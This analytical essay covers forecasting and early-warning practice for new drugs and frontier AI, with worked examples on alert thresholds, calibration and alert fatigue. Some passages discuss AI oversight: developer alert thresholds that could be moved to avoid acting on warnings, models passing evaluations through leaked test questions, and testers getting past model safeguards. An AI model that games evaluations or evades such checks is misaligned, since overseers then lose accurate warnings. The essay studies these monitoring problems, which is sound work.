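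In their abstract, Doos and colleagues mistakenly report that almost two-thirds of the licensing predictions made in the last two years before the licence were accurate. Their results section shows that companies made 65 percent of their accurate predictions (17 of 26) in those two years. That figure leaves out the inaccurate predictions from the same period. The table gives the accuracy, with the first row's total calculated from the published percentages.

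| When the company made its prediction | Predictions | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years of the licence | 63 | 17 | 27% |
| More than two years before the licence | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| All | 108 | 26 | 24% |

Someone who read only the abstract would put far too much trust in a predicted date 18 months away. The table also weakens the usual assumption that predictions become much more accurate as the date approaches, because the gap between 27 and 20 percent could easily be chance in a sample this small.

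Of the 45 long-range predictions, 30 were too optimistic, nine were accurate and six were too pessimistic. New drugs licensed later than the company had predicted were an average of 10.4 months late, and those licensed sooner were an average of 4.8 months early.

Some of the long-range optimism comes from how the study sorted the predictions. Suppose the maker of orvanexine, the invented kidney drug, expects a licence in 18 months and gets it after 30. Doos and colleagues would count this as a prediction made more than two years ahead, because they measured back from the actual licence. Delayed drugs therefore tend to end up in the long-range group. A scanner couldn't know at the time that the prediction belonged there, because they would have only the company's estimate of 18 months.

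However, the study covers only drugs licensed by the end of 2013. It leaves out wrong predictions about drugs that were still waiting for a licence or had failed, so the companies' full record was probably worse.

An agency that plans around a company's optimistic date for a new drug wastes some work but is rarely unprepared. NICE now gets up to 24 months' notice, and its appraisal and the start of NHS funding take about eleven, so it still has enough time if a drug arrives five months early. If the drug is ten months late, the briefing goes out of date and somebody has to redo part of it.

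### Revising a forecast

An agency can issue an early forecast and then correct it. ECRI, which ran the American scanning systems, reviewed 20 predictions it had made between 2007 and 2010 about four technologies: three-dimensional breast X-rays, single-room proton therapy for cancer, heart valves inserted through a blood vessel, and robot-assisted surgery. Five of the 20 were wrong. Lerner, ECRI's president, published the review with two colleagues in 2015, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Health technology predictions are 75 percent accurate, study finds* describes it.

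According to ECRI Institute (2015), all five concerned two technologies that depended more on "time-sensitive variables". Lerner concluded that frequent revision could improve accuracy, especially for complex technologies that change how doctors treat a disease.

This is reasonable advice, but the study is weak evidence for it. ECRI checked its own forecasts against its own updated forecasts from 2013 and 2014. The 20 predictions also covered only four technologies, so they give less information than 20 predictions about separate technologies, because one wrong assumption can make several related predictions wrong. Even so, few organisations have done as much. In 24x7, a trade magazine, Lerner expressed surprise that so few forecasters examine their own work.

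Forecasts of drug spending give a better test of revision, because sales figures arrive every month, and they also show how large the first errors can be. Geenen, Boersma and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of budget impact estimations and impact on patient access*, studied four of the new hepatitis C treatments in the Netherlands. The national health care institute had forecast spending of €388 million to €510 million, depending on which patients the government agreed to cover. The government chose the policy forecast to cost €510 million, but actual spending from January 2014 to March 2018, at list prices, was €248 million, less than half that amount.

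The forecasters had not allowed for the time the government would take to decide on funding, which left very few patients with access during most of 2014. They also misjudged how rival drugs would divide the market, predicting a 35 percent share for one combination of drugs that got less than 10 percent. The number of patients was uncertain too. The government also acted on the forecast. Because it worried about the cost, it restricted the first drug to the sickest patients, which lowered spending on that drug and made the forecast partly wrong.

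Cancer drugs show a similar pattern. *Affordability of oncology drugs* (Geenen, Jut and colleagues, 2020) compared forecast and actual Dutch sales for ten of them. The forecasts totalled €141 million, and actual sales totalled €82 million. On average, each drug's sales were 64 percent of its forecast.

*A novel method for predicting the budget impact of innovative medicines* (Geenen, Belitser and colleagues, 2020) describes a statistical model that revised its forecast every month and was tested on 44 cancer drugs. Error was measured as a ratio, so an error of 2 means the forecast was half or double the true amount. With no sales data, the average error was 6.4. It fell steeply over the first five months of sales and stopped falling after ten. The median error across all forecasts was 1.57.

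Almost half of the model's forecasts came within 40 percent of actual spending, compared with only one in five official forecasts in a Welsh study that Geenen and colleagues cite. The comparison favors the model, which used sales figures that the Welsh forecasters did not have. A ministry usually has to decide whether to pay for a drug before it has sold much, which is when the model is least accurate.

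The results suggest that an agency gains most by revising its forecast often just after a new kind of evidence starts to arrive, and that it can revise less often once the forecast stops changing. It should also keep its old forecasts. Doos and colleagues could check the companies' dates only because the centre had stored them.

### How fast AI moves

Drugs take years to pass through trials, so a year-old forecast about one may still be useful, but forecasts about AI go out of date much faster.

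The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

METR, the independent evaluator, publishes a series that goes back further. It measures a model's "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR expects a model with a 50 percent time horizon of five hours to succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert five hours. The model may take more or less time.

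Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it was about five hours. That November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a work week and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

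The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the series to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

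Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a small improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more improvement.

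Both series are also weighted towards work that someone can check. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scanners should therefore not use a chart of software tasks to predict when AI will be able to run a research programme.

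### Have AI forecasters been too late?

Drug companies tended to give dates that were too soon. The best-documented forecasts about AI went wrong in the other direction.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting all kinds of events. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks and contests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

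| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their mistakes on the four questions were not independent, though, because the same improvement in language models led to all four results, and anyone who underestimated it would get every question wrong.

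The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so these forecasters were not cautious about all new technology.

Later forecasts of AI have also been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years and now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. November's figure of a work week is close to the top of Cotra's range, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Davidson (2026) likewise wrote in *Updates from METR report* that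 AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

Longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but unbiased forecasters should revise towards later dates about as often as towards earlier ones, and most revisions over the past five years have been towards earlier dates.

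*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that, among technology forecasts in general, overestimates of the time to an event were as common as underestimates.

The difference between drugs and AI probably comes partly from the kind of event being forecast. One company has to get one drug through a series of steps, and a delay at any step delays the licence. An AI milestone usually counts as soon as any developer reaches it, so a setback at one company matters little if another succeeds. Drug companies were also predicting their own products, perhaps with investors in mind, while most forecasters in the tournament were outsiders. A fairer comparison would use the dates that AI developers announce for their own models.

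I don't expect AI forecasts to always predict dates that are too late, since forecasters embarrassed by past misses may overcorrect. For now, the direction of the error makes AI harder to plan for than new drugs. The health service gets extra time when a drug arrives later than its maker predicted, but defenders lose time they had counted on when AI progresses faster than forecast.

Simple methods help somewhat. Across the tournament's 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a rule that extended the current trend, though the median did much better than individuals. But the forecast depends on which trend is extended. Using the long-run rate, Cotra got a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. The recent rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have given about 50 hours, starting from five hours a year earlier.

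Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. At the current rate, the time horizon would change tenfold between annual reviews of a forecast, but less than twofold between quarterly reviews. Reviewing forecasts every quarter, and again after any surprising result, seems a reasonable minimum.

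### An alarm set below the danger level

Some AI developers rely less on forecasting a date and more on testing their models repeatedly, with an alarm set somewhat below the capability level that worries them. Google DeepMind calls these tests "early warning evaluations" and, when it introduced them, promised to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level (Google DeepMind, 2024).

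Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the policy that contains these tests, dated from May 2024 to April 17, 2026. The last of these, version 3.1, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are thresholds for stronger safeguards. One covers a model that gives substantial help with highly damaging cyberattacks. Below each critical level is an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base the alert threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information.

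When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include tighter security for the model's weights or restrictions on how people can use it. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Moving the threshold is sensible if the tests turned out to be too easy. But a company under pressure to release a model could also move it to avoid acting on a correct warning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve developers' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. An outside monitor should ask for the date and reason each time a developer moves an alert threshold.

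The timing of the tests is another weak point, because it is tied mostly to releases, and a model's abilities can grow between them. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for later versions that are substantially more capable.

### How wide the margin has to be

The right distance between the alert and the critical level depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long it needs to respond. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert level at one test and keeps improving until the next. If its ability doubles at a steady rate, the alert level should be no higher than:

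A = C / 2^((T + R) / D)

Here A is the alert level, C the critical level, T the time between tests, R the time needed to respond and D the doubling time, with all times in months.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and tests every three months. This is a simplification, because Google's actual levels describe kinds of harm. The table gives the highest safe alert level for each of three rates of progress.

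| Doubling time | Alert level if the response is immediate | Alert level if the response takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 119 hours | 88 hours |
| 3.6 months | 90 hours | 50 hours |
| 1.8 months | 50 hours | 16 hours |

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert threshold has to be 50 hours, less than a third of the critical level. Rijo describes Google's alert thresholds as marginally below the critical levels. A marginal gap would be enough only if the company tested very often and could respond almost at once.

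The formula assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in steps as new models are released. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was about 2.4 times as long. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have made it only 1.6 times as long. A company should therefore make the margin at least as wide as the largest recent jump between models.

The alert level also has to allow for measurement error. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR (2026) had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. If the test may understate a model's real ability by a factor of 2.3, the possible error in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the company should also divide the alert level by 2.3, which lowers it from 50 hours to about 22. The best public models passed that level during 2026.

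None of this works unless someone can measure the critical level, because otherwise nobody can calculate a margin below it. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often define the risk they will accept with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose the company sets its alert at 50 hours, to allow three months between tests and three months to respond. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. A model that was just below the alert level at the last test now reaches the critical level in three months instead of six. The next test detects it on the day it becomes dangerous, so the company has no time to respond.

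To get its margin back, the company has to lower the alert level or learn to respond faster. Even if it tested every day, it would have three months between the alert and the critical level, which is exactly how long its response takes. That would leave no allowance for a sudden jump or a measurement error.

Google's policy allows the company to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too small. But the company first has to notice that progress has sped up, and two recent assessments show how hard that can be.

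In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A month before METR's report, Google reported no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest model.

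Both may be right, since the companies may be progressing at different rates. But a margin wide enough at one company could be far too narrow at the other.

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that Anthropic had already reached it.

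A threshold based on the rate of progress gives little warning, because a company can measure faster progress only after it has begun. An earlier alarm would have to use something that changes first, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help.

A cautious company would set its margin for the fastest progress it considers plausible rather than the average, but this soon becomes impractical. If progress tripled in speed, the doubling time would be 1.2 months, and the alert level in the example would fall to five hours. The best model had already reached that level by January 2026, so the alert would have been active for most of the year.

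With a doubling time of only 1.2 months, the company would have to prepare its response before the alarm. If it had already secured the weights, tested its restrictions on users and agreed on who could stop a release, it might need two weeks to respond instead of three months. If it also ran tests every two weeks, the alert level could still be about 94 hours.

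## Setting alert thresholds and keeping probabilities calibrated

Scanners seldom know whether a warning will prove right. At best they have a probability, and they must decide how high it has to be before they warn anyone. That threshold depends on what people will do in response and what they would lose by acting on a false warning.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose orvanexine, the invented kidney drug, is not yet licensed, and a group of hospitals is deciding whether to start training nurses to give it. If the hospitals train the nurses and the drug fails, they will have wasted £200,000. If it succeeds, having the nurses ready will save £1.2 million after the cost of training.

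Call the cost of acting on a false alarm F, the saving from acting on a true warning M, and the probability that the warning is true p. Acting pays on average if the expected saving is larger than the expected waste:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the alert threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

For the hospitals this is 200,000 / 1,400,000, or 14 percent. They should train the nurses if the drug has a better than one-in-seven chance of a licence. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F:

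| Saving from a true warning, compared with the cost of a false alarm | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 39% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 6 times | 14% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

The English scanning centre's PPV was 14 percent in one study and 39 percent in the other. An alert with a 14 percent chance of being right is worth issuing if M is more than about six times F. At 39 percent, M only has to be more than about 1.6 times F.

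Weather forecasters use a slightly different form of the same rule, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies to Aesop's fable. When the boy shouts, six villagers run up the hill and each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Here F is $60, and M is $540 because the villagers still lose $60 of work when the wolf is real.

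F and M are often hard to estimate, but every threshold implies a ratio between them, even if nobody has calculated it. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) argue in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* that a warning agency should state its losses as numbers and let outsiders criticise them. They examined a tool that Britain's Met Office used to suggest green, yellow, amber or red warnings from the likelihood and impact of bad weather. The tool had no explicit figure for the loss from a false alarm. They built an alternative with stated losses for a typical member of the public and tried it on rainfall in Devon, where it issued more high-level warnings than the Met Office's tool.

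Responding to an alert costs some users more than others. A company that sells synthetic DNA can recheck a month of orders for a few thousand dollars, while an AI developer that delays a release may lose millions. If a monitor sends both companies only a yes-or-no alert, its threshold will be wrong for at least one of them. If it sends the probability, each can apply its own threshold.

### Why a good average can hide bad alerts

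The threshold applies to each alert, but PPV is an average over all of them. Many of a scanner's alerts may therefore not be worth issuing, even if its PPV is respectable.

In the reconstructed 2004 table, the English centre flagged 36 technologies, of which five proved important. The results below are invented and assume the centre had sorted its flags into strong and weak. If M is ten times F, the threshold is 9 percent.

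| | Flags | Right | Wrong | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 4 | 8 | 32 F |
| Weak | 24 | 1 | 23 | −13 F |
| All | 36 | 5 | 31 | 19 F |

Only 4 percent of the weak flags were right, and the centre would have done better without them. The system still appears to be set correctly because its overall PPV of 14 percent is above the threshold. An agency can find this problem only if it records how confident it was in each flag.

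People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating false alerts, assuming that a 10 percent threshold makes 90 percent of alerts false. Roulston and Smith show that if a forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, only 45 percent of alerts will be false, because most will have probabilities well above the threshold. The false share is higher for rare dangers, since most of those alerts are only just above the threshold.

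### Rare events need a second test

PPV falls as important developments become rarer. The next table shows how far it would fall, and how large M would then have to be, for a scanner that checks 10,000 signals with the 71 percent sensitivity and 73 percent specificity that Simpson and colleagues found. The first row uses the base rate from their study.

| Share of signals that matter | True alerts | False alarms | PPV | M must be at least |
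|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 405 | 2,546 | 14% | 6 F |
| 1% | 71 | 2,673 | 2.6% | 38 F |
| 0.1% | 7 | 2,697 | 0.3% | 380 F |

Someone who scans for rare dangers with a test of this quality will be wrong nearly every time.

A second, better test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of signals matter and the scanner checks each of the 2,744 it has flagged with a test that has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The test keeps 64 of the 71 true alerts and 134 of the 2,673 false alarms. PPV rises from 2.6 percent to about 32 percent, and M only has to be about twice F.

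This improvement comes with more misses. The first test misses 29 of the 100 important signals and the second discards another seven, so together they catch only 64 percent.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million, a true warning saves $20 million and the second test costs $100,000 per signal. Acting on every flag from the first test would lose about $1.25 billion, while retesting the flagged signals and acting only on those that pass would gain about $870 million after paying for the tests.

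Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient at once or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, and if it is between the two, the doctor should test first. With the costs above, the thresholds are 0.8 percent and 29 percent. A signal flagged by the first test has a 2.6 percent chance of mattering, so it should get the second test. An unflagged signal should not, because its chance is only 0.4 percent.

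Waiting for a test also delays the decision. If a developer plans to release a model's weights next week and the test takes a month, the monitor has to decide without the result.

The calculation also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose both are written exams in virology, and some models do well only because the questions were in their training data. A model that passes the first exam this way may well pass the second the same way. If 20 percent of the false alarms passed the second test instead of 5 percent, PPV would fall from 32 percent to about 11 percent. The second test should therefore work differently from the first. After a written exam, for instance, testers could check whether the model helps volunteers carry out a harmless laboratory procedure.

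### What false alarms do to the people who get them

The formula so far assumes that people respond to every alert, but in the fable they stop responding. Hospitals and weather services have measured whether this happens in real life.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Their computers showed reminders, such as when a patient was due for a vaccine, and warnings about dangerous drug combinations and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

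Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If that effect compounds, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

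The researchers expected clinicians to tire of new reminders over the months, but found no evidence of this in the six they could follow. But *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large American medical centres where the share of allergy warnings that doctors overrode rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013.

Many of the warnings were irrelevant and doctors were right to override them, so neither result proves that doctors ignored warnings they should have heeded. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked at 22 systematic reviews and found that only one explained how to tell whether alert fatigue was present and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known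 starting level, which someone must record before alerts begin to accumulate.

Tornado warnings are a closer match to warnings about disasters, and about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. The evidence conflicts on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) used a survey of people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Yet respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The researchers urged caution about their result. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used a survey of 4,162 people in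 the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter.

American forecasters have acted as though the effect is real. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the economist Kevin Simmons explains that they now use a higher threshold for warnings, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons defends the change because tornadoes have been more likely to kill people in areas with many false alarms.

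Roulston and Smith calculated how far a forecaster should raise the warning threshold if false alarms put people off. They considered a danger where the response costs 1 percent of the possible loss, so the ordinary threshold is a 1 percent probability. They assumed that people comply less as the threshold falls. In one version, 40 percent of people act on warnings when the threshold is 1 percent, and 79 percent do when it is 30 percent. With probabilities spread almost evenly, the best threshold was about 30 percent, and using it halved the average cost.

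But in the case where high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the cost by less than 5 percent. People would act only on near-certain warnings, which the forecaster could rarely issue. Severe AI risks probably resemble this second case more than the first, so a monitor would gain little by waiting for near-certainty before issuing a warning.

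A monitor of AI risks can do more by changing who gets each alert and how often. It would mostly write to officials, developers and security staff, who receive alerts as part of their work, like the clinicians in Ancker's study. It should not send them the same warning again unless something has changed. It could also use several alert levels, as the Met Office does. A "please read this" alert can have a threshold of 2 percent because it takes only ten minutes of an official's time, but a "stop the release" alert needs a much higher threshold.

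### Do 10 percent events happen 10 percent of the time?

A threshold is only as good as the probabilities people compare with it. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual check is to group past forecasts by probability and count how many in each group came true. Here are the results for a hypothetical AI monitor that made 100 forecasts.

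| Probability given | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The monitor's probabilities look somewhat too low. They add up to 34 expected events, and 41 happened. If the monitor were perfectly calibrated, 41 or more events would happen about one time in 20, so the shortfall is probably a real fault, though it could be chance.

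Small errors in probability matter most near the threshold. If M is seven times F, the threshold is 12.5 percent, so the monitor would not have issued an alert for any of the 40 events it rated at 10 percent. Six of them, or 15 percent, happened. Acting on all 40 would have prevented six misses, worth 42 F, and added 34 false alarms, worth 34 F, for a net gain of 8 F.

The Brier score, which a weather forecaster introduced in 1950, sums up a set of forecasts in one number. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average of these squares:

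Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The invented monitor's score is 0.18. Someone who said 41 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.24, because the score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

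However, the Brier score works badly for rare and serious events. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for an easily cured condition that affects 20 percent of patients. One test has 50 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and the other has 95 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity. Doctors should prefer the more sensitive test, because a missed case is fatal and the treatment is mild. But the less sensitive test gets the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better), because most patients are healthy and it is right about more of them.

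Assel and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit. In the terms used here, it is:

Net benefit = (true alerts − false alarms × F / M) / number of cases

At a threshold of 5 percent, where M is 19 times F, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the other test has a net benefit of 0.098. For every 100 patients, the sensitive test is therefore as useful as one that found 17 cases with no false alarms, and the other is as useful as one that found 10. Treating every patient without testing would have a net benefit of 0.158, so using the test with the better Brier score is worse than treating everyone.

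The problem gets worse with rarer events. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, a forecaster who always says 1 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says zero has an expected score of 0.0100. No one could tell the two apart by their scores within a lifetime. A monitor should therefore publish a calibration table and the net benefit of its alerts alongside any Brier score.

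### Small questions about a large danger

A monitor that is worried about an AI-designed pandemic has no past cases to learn from, but it can forecast smaller events that would probably come first and that it can check within months. For example:

- Will a public model beat expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by June?
- Will an open-weight model match that score within the following year?
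- Will outside testers get past the safeguards on the next major model within a week of its release?
- Will at least two large DNA suppliers report a suspicious order in which the customer had used AI?

With 40 such questions a year, the monitor could fill in a table like the one above in two and a half years. If the events it called 30 percent likely kept happening 40 percent of the time, it could raise those estimates long before any disaster. The questions should cover separate developments, not just one company's next model.

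A good record on these questions gives only limited support to an estimate of the disaster's probability. Forecasters can be well calibrated between 10 and 90 percent and still be very bad at telling a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Checking the smallest probabilities takes a very large number of forecasts. Of a hundred events forecast at 1 percent, about one should happen, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see none happen 37 percent of the time.

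Errors can also multiply. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and the monitor gives each one a 30 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. That makes the disaster's probability 0.24 percent. If the right figure for each step is 40 percent, the disaster's probability is 1 percent, about four times as high. A 10-point error on each step would look minor in a calibration table. The calculation also leaves out any disaster that comes about in a way nobody thought of.

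### When the possible loss is enormous

People who study severe AI risks disagree about whether the threshold formula applies to those risks. Taken literally, it implies very low thresholds. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a false alarm costs $1 billion, people should act on any warning with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being right, provided that acting would prevent the catastrophe.

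The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about spending (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). During the covid pandemic, people gave up a large share of their economy to stop a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those it infected, which suggests that they would pay much more to avoid a disaster that could kill everyone. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well people could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have helped.

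Critics object that the probabilities in such calculations are invented. If one expert puts the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, only the first would act under a threshold of one in 10,000, and neither has data to settle the matter. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation*, arguing that people cannot even list the harms frontier AI might cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning if nobody can say what they are probabilities of. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to recognise it.

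The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that advises governments to rely less on predicting how likely and how severe each harm will be, and to spend more effort on removing weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to change course.

This is good advice, but governments would still have to choose which weak points to fix first. The formula can help with that even if nobody trusts the probabilities, because governments can use it to work out how high the probability would have to be to justify each possible response. The invented figures below compare a possible loss of $10 billion with one of $1 trillion, and assume that a stronger response prevents more of the loss.

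| Response to a worrying signal | Cost if it is a false alarm | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold for a $10 billion loss | Threshold for a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for details | $10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Pay for an independent test | $1 million | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Delay a release by three months | $1 billion | 50% | 17% | 0.2% |

If the experts' estimates range from 0.2 to 5 percent, they should all agree to ask questions and pay for a test, however large the loss would be. They need to argue only about the delay, because that decision depends on the size of the loss. Better evidence about the loss is therefore most valuable when the response is expensive.

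The formula also assumes that F is the same for every alert, which is reasonable for a few alerts a year but not at very low thresholds. At a threshold of one in 10,000, a monitor might issue thousands of alerts. No government could investigate them all, and each one would take staff away from the others, so each additional false alarm would do more harm than the last. Anyone who argues for a tiny threshold on the grounds that M is huge should also estimate F for that many alerts.

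### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate every year what an AI disaster would cost. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and two co-authors take the idea from terrorism insurance.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year since 2016, the Treasury has described an imaginary attack and asked insurers what they would lose. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. The scenarios are very specific. One gave the street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive bomb goes off, the weight of the explosive and the wind speed. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists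 blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Total losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

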